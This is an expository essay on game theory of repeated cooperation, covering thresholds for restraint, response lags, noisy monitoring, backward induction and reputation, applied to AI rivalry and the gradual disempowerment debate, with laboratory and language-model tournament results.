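# Repeated-game cooperation when AI shortens horizons and makes the end of the game visible

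## Why repetition can make restraint the selfish choice

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and remember what happened before. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use repeated games to explain why rivals with no authority above them often refrain from harming each other. Two firms can keep their prices high, or two countries their tariffs low, without liking each other. Each holds back because it expects the other to retaliate, and expects to lose more from the retaliation than it would gain from the attack.

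That explanation depends on how long the rivalry will last, how quickly each side can respond to the other, and whether the loser of one round is still around for the next. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change these conditions. Rivals may also act on advice from AI. If an adviser, human or AI, truthfully tells its principal which action serves that principal best and has no loyalty to the other side, when would it recommend restraint?

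### A single encounter

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, set it out with these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Restraint, which game theorists usually call cooperation, is the action that is best for both players if both take it. But each gains in the short run by defecting, or departing from it. The players choose at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

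A's adviser compares A's payoffs in each column. If B restrains, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by restraining. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by restraining. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so the adviser recommends it. B's adviser reasons in the same way, and both principals end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Neither adviser has made a mistake. Better forecasts or more intelligence on either side would not help, because the recommendation doesn't depend on what the other side will do.

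An enforceable contract or a strong enough concern for the other side's welfare would solve the problem. Axelrod deliberately ruled out contracts and treated any concern the players have for each other as already included in the payoffs. His players cannot bind themselves, change each other's payoffs, eliminate each other or walk away, so their remaining reason for restraint is the chance that they will meet again.

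### Adding a future

The effective weight on the future, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now, given the player's impatience and the chance that the game ends. A player who values next round's payoffs at 95 per cent of today's, and who sees a 10 per cent chance that there will be no next round, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9.

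Now suppose that B follows a trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then punish for a time or for ever. Take the harshest version, in which the punishment never ends. If A restrains throughout, A collects 3/(1 − δ). If A defects now, A collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

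δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If A cheats, A gains 2 points today but loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is exactly 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on, adds up to one), so the gain and loss cancel. Above 0.5 the loss is larger, so an honest adviser who knows that B plays this way recommends restraint purely for A's own benefit.

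B would also want to carry out its threat. Once both sides have switched to permanent defection, a player who returned to restraint alone would get 0 instead of 1. The pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and it remains one after somebody has cheated.

Axelrod (2000) pointed out in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation under less favourable conditions than any other strategy can. For the payoffs above, then, 0.5 is the minimum, and below it no threat is severe enough to keep two selfish players at steady mutual restraint.

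### When the other side's strategy is uncertain

The 0.5 threshold assumes A knows that B will cooperate as long as A does, but rivals seldom know this. Suppose instead that A must choose between the trigger strategy and always defecting, and thinks B is equally likely to play either one.

Against a trigger player, A's two options are worth what they were before, 3/(1 − δ) and 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Against a permanent defector, opening with restraint earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after, while defecting from the start earns 1 throughout. So a cautious opening costs A exactly 1 point if B turns out to be hostile. Giving each possibility equal weight, restraint is the better opening when

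3/(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 6 − 5δ, or δ ≥ 0.6. Even odds are only one possible belief, and the last column below gives the lowest probability of facing a trigger player at which restraint pays.

| δ | Restraint against a trigger player | Defection against a trigger player | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | no level is enough |
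| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | certainty |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | about 1 in 17 |

A long future therefore deters cheating and also gives players more reason to try trusting each other, because one lost point at the start is small compared with what a cooperative partner would bring. The reverse matters more where AI is concerned. As δ falls towards 0.5, an adviser needs to be increasingly certain that the other side will cooperate before recommending the same restraint.

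Experiments suggest that the stricter threshold is closer to how people behave. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) used a set of axioms to derive a critical δ that is always higher than the standard one, and found that it predicted cooperation well in the laboratory. A companion paper, *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, derives the same critical value from how risky cooperation is compared with always defecting, which is the safe choice. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) proposed a different critical δ for players who can communicate before they choose, and found it useful for predicting what they do.

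Even 0.6 may be too low. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation prevailed only under conditions more stringent than a threshold based on this kind of risk. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pooled results from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In such experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, and the probability that it does serves as δ.

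With practice, people learn to cooperate when a repeated game is likely to continue and to defect when it is likely to end soon. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts opening cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth. AI developers and governments will not get fifteen practice games, so beginners' weaker response to δ may be the better guide to their behaviour, unless good advice can replace experience.

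### The folk theorem

The trigger calculation is a special case of the folk theorem, a much more general family of results in game theory. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved an early version, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the single game by threatening to return to that equilibrium for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Their result always holds for two players, but with three or more it needs an extra condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 example, both versions cover the same outcomes, because a player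 can always secure at least 1 by defecting, and mutual defection also gives each player 1.

The result depends on four assumptions. First, the players must not know when the game will end. If the end is fixed and known, as Fudenberg and Maskin note, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Second, the players must give enough weight to the future. Third, they must be able to see a defection in order to punish it. Fourth, a player who is cheated must survive with the power to retaliate, which the model guarantees by starting the same game afresh each round.

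Under these conditions, the theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely. Permanent defection by both sides is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Lopsided bargains can also be equilibria. If δ is above about 0.84, A and B could both restrain in odd rounds while A openly exploits B in even ones. A would average 4 and B 1.5, and B would accept this because the alternative is 1. An honest adviser might recommend that B accept the arrangement, at least if no better one were available.

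Permanent punishment also hurts the punisher, so after a defection both sides have a reason to forgive and start again, and a would-be defector can foresee this. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games the prospect of such a fresh start strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. In this game, a different punishment avoids this problem. The defector restrains for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to restraint. The victim earns 5 in the punishment round and so has no reason to waive it. The defector gains 2 points by cheating but loses 3 one round later, so the scheme deters cheating when δ is at least 2/3. Permanent punishment needs only 0.5, so cooperation that survives renegotiation requires players to give the future more weight.

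### Axelrod and reciprocity

Axelrod studied the subject with a computer tournament. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played 14 of them, plus one that moved at random, against each other. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It restrains in the first round, then copies whatever the other side did last. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, many of them designed to do better, and tit for tat won again.

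Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. A player using it never defects first, answers a defection at once, forgives after answering, and is easy to read. Permanent retaliation shares the first two properties but never forgives, and it came seventh of 14 in his first tournament and 52nd of 62 in his second. Axelrod's explanation was that one exploratory defection, or one misread signal, locks both players into punishment for good. Permanent retaliation, though theorists favour it, is therefore a poor threat against a rival whose moves are hard to interpret. Tit for tat is milder but needs a somewhat longer future to sustain cooperation. A cheat can alternate between defecting and cooperating against it, earning 5, then 0, then 5 again, and steady restraint does at least as well only when δ is at least 2/3.

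Axelrod proved that when δ is high enough, no strategy, including tit for tat, is best against every opponent. The best reply to someone who always defects, for example, is to defect. He called the influence of expected later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future. Where that shadow is long enough, reciprocity can take hold even between enemies. On the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers often defied their commanders by avoiding shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same. They did so because the same small units faced each other for long periods, not out of friendship. Cooperation between rivals can also harm other people. Two firms that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, which is why pricing algorithms that appear to do this have drawn so much attention.

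### Truthful advisers and gradual disempowerment

The question about advice comes out of a recent dispute over AI risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that humanity could lose control of its future without machines suddenly seizing power. They reasoned that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because they depend on human work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces people. Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that hands its decisions to AI, and those who resist eventually lose their place. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

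Some critics reply that the story leaves out the advice people would get. If AI systems are truthful and loyal to the people they serve, a shareholder or minister can ask what will happen if they delegate power, and they will choose something else if told that they will end up disempowered. This reply is strong when the person who delegates also bears the harm. But its proponents concede that coordination problems may be an exception. Suppose two firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by handing control to AI whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If they meet only once, a truthful adviser will tell each firm to hand over control.

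If the firms will meet again, can see what the other has delegated and can respond in kind, the same adviser with the same narrow loyalty may recommend holding back. How much repetition helps depends on which game the rivals are in. In one version of the dispute, a defender of the disempowerment thesis imagined two groups with AI systems, of which only the more powerful would survive the week, and predicted that the group willing to drop human control would win. A critic asked why both could not survive. The folk theorem doesn't apply to the imagined contest, which has one round, a known end date and a loser who cannot retaliate. It may apply to a rivalry that goes on for decades between two surviving firms.

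AI could make real rivalries more like the week-long contest in several ways. Faster change may end the present game sooner, which would lower δ. If the players also know when it will end, backward induction (solving a game from its last round to its first) can extend defection from the last round back to the present. A large enough lead may let one side win a prize that leaves nobody able to punish it. Outsiders may find it hard to observe work inside data centres, and so respond to a defection too late to matter. Very rapid economic growth may change the present value of payoffs some years away. The stakes may also keep rising, so that a player who showed restraint in every small round later faces a temptation far larger than the 5 points in the example.

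## Faster change brings the end nearer and can make retaliation quicker

So far δ has been a single number. It depends on three others, and AI could push two of them in opposite directions. The discount rate r is the rate per year at which a player marks down later payoffs out of impatience. The hazard rate λ is the probability per unit of time that the game ends, given that it has not ended yet. The response lag Δ is the time between a defection and the other side's punishment of it. Together they give

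δ = exp(−(r + λ)Δ).

The value of a future payoff shrinks at the rate r + λ, and the exponential compounds this over one response lag. A round is therefore the time during which a defector can profit before the other side responds. If A breaks an understanding in January and B needs until April to find out and retaliate, the round is three months long, however many decisions A makes in between.

Here, an end is any event after which B can no longer punish A or the punishment no longer matters, such as a merger or a new technology that makes the old rivalry irrelevant. λ covers only ends that would come regardless of what A does now, so it excludes a defection that itself ends the game.

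If the hazard λ is constant at 0.5 a year, the game lasts two more years on average, and players who reach the fifth year still expect two more. They never reach a round they know to be the last, so they cannot begin backward induction. A fixed deadline two years away leaves the same average time but gives them a known last round to reason back from. A hazard that everyone expects to keep rising is less safe than a constant one, because the date when δ will fall too low to sustain cooperation can serve as a last round.

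### Counting response lags instead of years

With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and the same hazard of 0.5, δ is exp(−0.55 × 0.25), or about 0.87, if B needs three months to respond. An honest adviser who knows that B follows the trigger strategy then recommends restraint, because δ is well above the level needed to sustain it. If B needs eighteen months, δ is about 0.44 and the same adviser recommends cheating. Only B's speed differs between the two cases, since the players expect two years together in both.

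If A cheats, it gains 2 points per unit of time until B responds and loses 2 per unit of time afterwards, so cheating pays when more than half of the future's present value falls before the response. The break-even lag is ln 2/(r + λ) = 0.693/0.55, or about 1.26 years. The stricter thresholds from the previous section require a shorter lag, below about eleven months for 0.6 (even odds) and below about nine months for 2/3 (tit for tat).

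| Expected time left | δ with a 3-month lag | δ with an 18-month lag | Longest lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.98 | 0.86 | 6.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.94 | 0.69 | 2.8 years |
| 2 years | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.77 | 0.21 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 months |

Leaving impatience aside, restraint pays when the expected time left is at least 1.44 times the response lag, so calendar time alone is a poor guide. Two traders who expect to compete for two more weeks and can answer each other within a day have a δ of about 0.93, which is high enough to sustain restraint. Two governments that expect twenty more years of rivalry but would need fifteen to discover and answer a violation have a δ of about 0.47, which is too low.

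If AI cuts the expected time left from eight years to two and the response lag stays at one year, δ falls from 0.84 to 0.58. That is enough for restraint against a known trigger player, but not if there is only an even chance that the opponent is one. If monitoring and reaction also become four times faster, the lag drops to three months and δ is 0.87, slightly higher than before the change, because impatience discounts payoffs less over a shorter round. So a uniform acceleration would leave cooperation about as easy as it was. Cooperation becomes harder when the end moves closer but some part of the response stays slow. B has to notice the defection, decide on a response and carry it out. Software might shorten the first step to minutes, but if B's response depends on a vote in a legislature or on building a factory, the total lag may hardly change.

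A's temptation to defect depends on how long B takes to respond to a defection, rather than on A's own response time. If A's defections would take years to come to light, B can infer that A's adviser will recommend cheating, so B has no reason to cooperate either. An honest adviser may therefore tell A to make itself easier for B to monitor, purely for A's own benefit.

### When faster reactions make cooperation harder

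All of this assumes that B eventually sees exactly what A did. Often B sees only a signal, such as a market price, that depends on both A's conduct and chance. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before accumulated information reaches the players. With perfect monitoring the three are equivalent, as the formula for δ suggests. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still always expands the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes reduce it when the interest rate is small.

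The reason is that under noise, players can't rely on the threat of punishment alone and must sometimes carry it out. Bad readings sometimes occur even when both sides have restrained themselves, but players must still punish some of them, or a cheat could always blame bad luck. Each mistaken punishment reduces the gains from cooperation, and shorter rounds produce more mistakes.

Suppose that a full year of cheating by A would lower the year's total reading by two standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings scatter by chance. B reviews the total once a year and punishes A if it is at least two standard deviations below normal. B would then punish A about once every 44 years if A restrains itself, and half the time if A cheats.

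With quarterly rather than annual reviews, A gains only a quarter as much by cheating for one round, so a quarter of the extra risk of punishment is enough to deter it. But each review also separates cheating from bad luck only half as well. Cheating shifts a three-month total by a quarter as much as a yearly total, while random variation falls only by half, because ups and downs partly cancel over longer periods. The table below keeps the severity of punishment fixed and sets each cutoff to deter cheating equally well.

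| Length of a round | Effect of cheating on one reading, in standard deviations | Mistaken punishments |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | about one in 44 years |
| Three months | 1 | about one in 14 years |
| One month | 0.58 | about one in 6 years |
| One week | 0.28 | about one in 2 years |

Judging several weak readings together fails as a remedy when players can change course between readings, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explained in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). In their model, two firms keep the price up by limiting their output, and each sees only a noisy price that depends on total output. Suppose they agree to start a price war only if two successive readings, taken together, look bad. After a poor first reading, both firms have a reason to cut output to avert the war. Each foresees this, so it overproduces at first and expects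 its rival to bear part of the cost of raising the price again.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that as rounds become very short, the best profits the firms can sustain fall to the level they would earn without cooperation. Very long rounds also hurt cooperation because a firm that cheats gains too much before the others react, so cooperation works best at some length in between.

The proof needs information that arrives continuously, without sudden events, and a signal that doesn't reveal which player deviated. The second condition caused trouble for a cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to hold a target price. When the price came in low, the European firms, at a dinner in Chicago, blamed the American producer ADM, which was in fact overproducing. ADM's executive answered that one could point a lot of fingers. The cartel then had a trade association collect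 each company's sales every month, and required any firm that sold too much to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The sales figures came less often than price information, but they showed which firm had cheated.

In the model of Abreu and colleagues, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe it, players who react very quickly can still cooperate to a limited degree if defection makes a distinct piece of bad news more likely. They can't if cooperation instead makes good news more likely, because a short wait without good news is almost no evidence of what the other side did. AI monitoring that exposes a particular violation by a particular rival would therefore help in the way the formula for δ implies, but faster updates of an ambiguous total might not.

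Laboratory evidence that speed harms cooperation is weaker than the theoretical case. When players can observe each other's actions clearly, speed helps. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea ran a 60-second prisoner's dilemma and found median cooperation of about 90 per cent when people could adjust almost continuously, and close to zero when they could choose only once. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) reports an experiment in which observation was noisy. The 96 participants chose between a low and a high output, saw only a price with a random component, and had to keep each choice for one, two or three periods. The researchers set the payoffs so that cooperation was an equilibrium only when choices lasted two periods.

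Over the whole experiment, cooperation hardly differed between treatments, at 25 per cent with a lag of one or two periods and 21 per cent with a lag of three. In the early games, cooperation was highest with the one-period lag. It then declined over seven games with the one-period and three-period lags but not with the two-period lag. Cooperation ended highest with the two-period lag, though the final difference from the one-period lag was not statistically significant. Bigoni and colleagues had expected the benefit of speed to be easier to grasp than its drawback, and the decline with practice fits that.

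### Random endings and fixed endings

In experiments, a higher probability that the game continues also makes it longer on average, and people might cooperate more in long games for reasons unrelated to future punishment. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), separated the effect of a possible future from the effect of length. He recruited 390 students for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, paid them according to their points, and never paired the same two people in more than one game. In half the sessions, a public roll of a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game continued, with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected lengths were one, two and four rounds. In the other half, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and everyone knew the length.

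With random endings, cooperation rose from 9 per cent in single-round games to 27 per cent at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 37 per cent at 3/4. These figures leave out the first three games of each treatment, when people were still learning. The percentages of players who cooperated under random and fixed endings were as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
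| Random ending, four rounds expected | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Fixed ending after four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random ending, two rounds expected | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Fixed ending after two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |

Both groups expected the same number of rounds at the start, but those with a random ending cooperated more in the first round. By the fourth round of the fixed games, cooperation had fallen to about the level of a single encounter. Overestimating the length of random games cannot explain the difference, because 93 per cent of people in an additional experiment by Dal Bó estimated the length correctly or too low. As people played more games, cooperation declined under every fixed ending but not when the ending was random.

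Dal Bó also tested two sets of payoffs. In theory, players could sustain mutual cooperation only if the continuation probability, δ, was at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second. With δ at 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first set and 19 per cent under the second. The difference supports the theory, although 19 per cent is low for an outcome both players would prefer.

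The first set also allowed players to take turns exploiting each other. So does the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where turn-taking is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.25, half the minimum for steady restraint. Dal Bó saw little turn-taking. On an index where perfect alternation scores 100, pairs averaged about 13 when turn-taking was an equilibrium and 7 when it was not. An adviser who proposed turn-taking would have to explain it to both sides.

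Dal Bó and Fréchette's regression estimates from pooled data give rough numbers for the earlier example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Lengthening the response lag from three months to eighteen lowers δ from 0.87 to 0.44. The estimates imply that this would reduce opening cooperation from 58 to 50 per cent in people's first repeated game, from 62 to 40 per cent by the seventh, and from 73 to 37 per cent by the fifteenth. These figures are extrapolated from laboratory games played for small sums, and even in those games δ leaves much of the variation in cooperation unexplained. At a continuation probability of 0.875, cooperation could be an equilibrium in every treatment, yet opening cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 30 to 86 per cent depending on the payoffs.

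Not every comparison of random and fixed endings agrees with Dal Bó's. Among the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, one found more trust in trust games with random endings once people had played many games. Another found that random endings did not raise contributions to a public good, though contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the end was fixed. A third found no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but its participants played only one repeated game and had no chance to learn.

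### Language models and the chance of another round

If people turn to AI for advice, it matters whether the AI adjusts its recommendation to δ. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs and told the models the probability that a match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent (a δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). Two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, played one another in five phases. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and weak ones lost them.

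| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 85% | 88% |
| 25 per cent | 77% | 87% |
| 75 per cent | 2% | 96% |

Google's model almost stopped cooperating when δ fell below the 0.5 minimum, as an honest adviser would recommend. OpenAI's model cooperated more than ever, and the selection rule had eliminated it by the third phase. It scored an average of 2.17 per move, only slightly less than the 2.21 of Google's model but below the field's average.

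Google's model sometimes weighed the horizon badly. In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending, its written reasoning cited that chance as grounds for favouring short-term points, and it defected against a forgiving version of tit for tat. At a δ of 0.75, returning to restraint would have earned it more points. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that newer ones have long since replaced, and the mix of opponents changed during the tournaments. The 96 per cent figure comes from only the two phases before the model disappeared. The results can't show how current systems would advise a firm or a government, but they show that two models given the same payoffs and the same odds of another round can make opposite choices.

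## Why a known last round can undo cooperation from the start

The threat of retaliation works only if a player's action now changes how the other side behaves next time. Game theorists show by backward induction that when both sides know which round is the last, that condition can fail in every round, including the first.

### Ten rounds, solved from the end

Suppose A and B play the running example exactly ten times, and each adds up its points. In round 10 nobody can retaliate later, so both defect, as they would in a single encounter. In round 9 both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now. A therefore loses nothing later by defecting, and it gains 2 points at once if B restrains or 1 point if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each player earns 10 points instead of the 30 that steady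 restraint would have earned. Game theorists call this backward spread of defection unravelling.

If both sides plan to start defecting in the same round, either one gains exactly 2 points by starting one round sooner, so each has a reason to defect before the other.

| Round in which both plan to start defecting | Each earns | A earns by starting one round sooner | B then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
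| 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | | |

Only in the last row can neither adviser suggest an improvement. A neutral go-between would not help either. In a correlated equilibrium, players may act on signals from a common source, and each finds it best to follow its signal. Abraham Neyman's discussion paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* notes that defection in every round is also the only result of any such equilibrium.

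The argument requires a fixed end and a one-shot game with a single equilibrium. It also requires common knowledge of the end and of both players' rationality, meaning that both know these things, both know that both know them, and so on without limit. Each step back from the last round uses one more layer of this knowledge. To defect in round 10, A needs to know only its own payoffs. In round 9, A must also know that B is rational to be sure what B will do in round 10. In round 8, A must also know that B knows that A is rational, and by round 1 the chain is nine layers long.

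Reputation in a wider community does not remove the problem if all its members share the same last date. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a game in which agents give up some of their own payoff to help a partner they will never meet again, hoping that others will help them in return. They proved that with a known last round, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which every threat is worth carrying out) is never to help, even if everyone can see all past actions.

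### Uncertain ends with a latest possible date

Backward induction can work without a fixed number of rounds, which few real rivalries have, as long as both sides know a date by which the game must be over. Suppose the last round is equally likely to be any of the first ten. The chance of another round, which equals δ if the players are not impatient, then falls as the game goes on.

| Round reached | δ | Further rounds expected |
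|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the game reaches round 10, both players will defect there, so restraint in round 9 has no reward, however likely round 10 is. As before, the same reasoning then rules out restraint in every earlier round. An adviser who looked only at the current δ would miss this and approve of restraint up to round 9, because δ has not yet fallen below the 0.5 minimum. The argument holds even when the players are very unlikely to reach the last possible round. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round but cannot go beyond round 1,000, the chance of reaching that round is below one in 10⁴⁵, yet perfectly rational players with common knowledge of the limit still defect in round 1.

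The argument can start without a latest possible end date if δ falls far enough. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives an example in which δ starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 from mutual restraint, 0 from mutual defection, and −3 from being cheated. If cheating a cooperator yields 5, steady restraint requires a δ of at least 0.6. The players can foresee when δ will drop below that level for good, so the only equilibrium is defection in every round, however slowly δ declines. If cheating yields 4, restraint requires a δ of only 0.5. Because δ always stays above that level, a slow enough decline allows the full range of folk-theorem outcomes.

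For unravelling, an end is therefore visible when it is common knowledge that δ will be too low to support any cooperation after some date. A short expected future is not enough by itself, because a constant hazard of the game ending never gives the players such a date. But if two AI developers come to share the conviction that one technology will settle their contest by a certain year at the latest, they can reason back from that year, even if their average forecast has not changed.

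Some cooperation can survive if players can vary their restraint by degrees. Benoît and Krishna describe a theorem by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which δ falls to zero. With a finite set of actions and a single one-shot equilibrium, cheating always gains at least some minimum amount, so the players can identify a date after which no punishment is large enough to deter it. If they can instead vary their restraint continuously, as when firms choose output levels, they can restrain themselves less as δ falls, and so need smaller threats. This sustains some cooperation if δ falls slowly enough, and a long, patient period beforehand can then support much fuller cooperation. This doesn't work when restraint comes in large steps, such as closing a facility or leaving it open.

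### Keeping something to lose in the last rounds

Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a finite number of rounds followed by an end-game. Cooperation in the earlier rounds is possible if a player who cheats still has enough to lose in the end-game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a cheater has nothing to lose there, because both players will defect in the end-game whatever happened earlier.

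One remedy is a game with more than one equilibrium in a single round. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, such a game can come close to any average outcome the folk theorem allows if it is repeated a finite but large enough number of times. The running example gains a second equilibrium if we add a third action that lets either player break off contact, which leaves both with 0 for that round. Mutual defection, worth 1 each, is still an equilibrium, and so is mutual breaking-off, because neither side can restore contact alone.

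Over ten rounds, A and B can now restrain themselves in rounds 1 to 8 and defect in rounds 9 and 10, threatening to break off contact for the rest of the game if either cheats before round 9. A player who cheats in round 8 gains 2 points and then loses 1 point in each of the last two rounds, so cheating brings no net gain. Each side earns 26 points, and in a longer game they would still fail to cooperate only in the final two rounds. With more players, not everyone needs two different one-shot equilibrium payoffs. Smith (1995) found the exact condition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. It is enough that one player has two such payoffs and that rewards and punishments for that player make it possible to discipline another, and so on through the group.

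This solution works better than most when players have capable advisers, since it already assumes perfect reasoning. Its weakness is that breaking off contact hurts both sides. After a defection, both advisers would see that 1 point each is better than 0 and might recommend a fresh start. Farrell and Maskin studied this renegotiation problem.

A prize at the end can avoid this. Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe an arrangement in which each player pays a small sum into a pool at the start, the pool grows with interest, and the players divide it when the game ends. Each player proposes a division, and they receive those shares if the proposals match and nothing otherwise. In the running example, a pool worth 4 points is enough. The players split it evenly if nobody has cheated and give all of it to the victim if somebody has. Cheating in round 10 gains a player 2 points but loses their 2-point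 share of the pool, so cooperation can last through the final round. The victim has no reason to waive the penalty because they receive the whole pool. Whoever holds the pool only has to compare the two proposals, not judge who cheated.

When players can respond quickly, each act of cheating gains less, so the pool can be smaller. Benoît and Krishna show that in a game of fixed calendar length, with frequent enough moves and patient players, a pool of any positive size is enough. An honest adviser could therefore recommend such a pool purely for its own principal's benefit. But the pool must keep its value after the rivalry ends, and the winner must be unable to seize it.

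### A small chance that the other side is a reciprocator

The players may also doubt each other's rationality. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that one player, B, sees a small chance p that the other, A, can only play tit for tat. Otherwise A is an ordinary selfish player. A knows which type of player it is.

A selfish A then has a reason to imitate tit for tat. Once A departs from tit for tat, its selfishness becomes common knowledge and both sides defect for the rest of the game. If many rounds remain, A loses more by revealing itself than it gains by cheating once. B can work this out and expects A to keep reciprocating for a long time, so B does well to cooperate even if it is almost sure that A is selfish. Near the end, A's reputation loses value and cooperation breaks down in a pattern that Kreps and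 colleagues describe as very complex.

They proved that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both, they defect only in the last few rounds. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula implies that both players cooperate whenever more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain. This threshold is 15 rounds if p is one half, 63 if it is 10 per cent and 603 if it is 1 per cent.

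A ten-round game would need a p above 86 per cent, so the guarantee is almost worthless for short games. But Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. With different payoffs and a p of 1, their formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, even though it should occur only in the last one.

The limit is measured in rounds, so a short response lag helps cooperation even when the end date is fixed. If the sides need three months to respond to each other, two years contain eight rounds, and the formula does not guarantee cooperation at any value of p. If they need only one week, two years contain about 104 rounds, and a p of 10 per cent guarantees cooperation for roughly the first forty weeks.

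The kind of doubt matters too. Suppose B's only doubt is whether A enjoys mutual restraint, and everybody knows that B is selfish. Kreps and colleagues show that both sides then defect throughout. If each side has this doubt about the other, long cooperation becomes possible again, but equilibria without it remain. Benoît and Krishna (1996) showed that a small chance of facing someone who is indifferent between all outcomes is enough to sustain everything the folk theorem allows, from fair cooperation to lopsided bargains.

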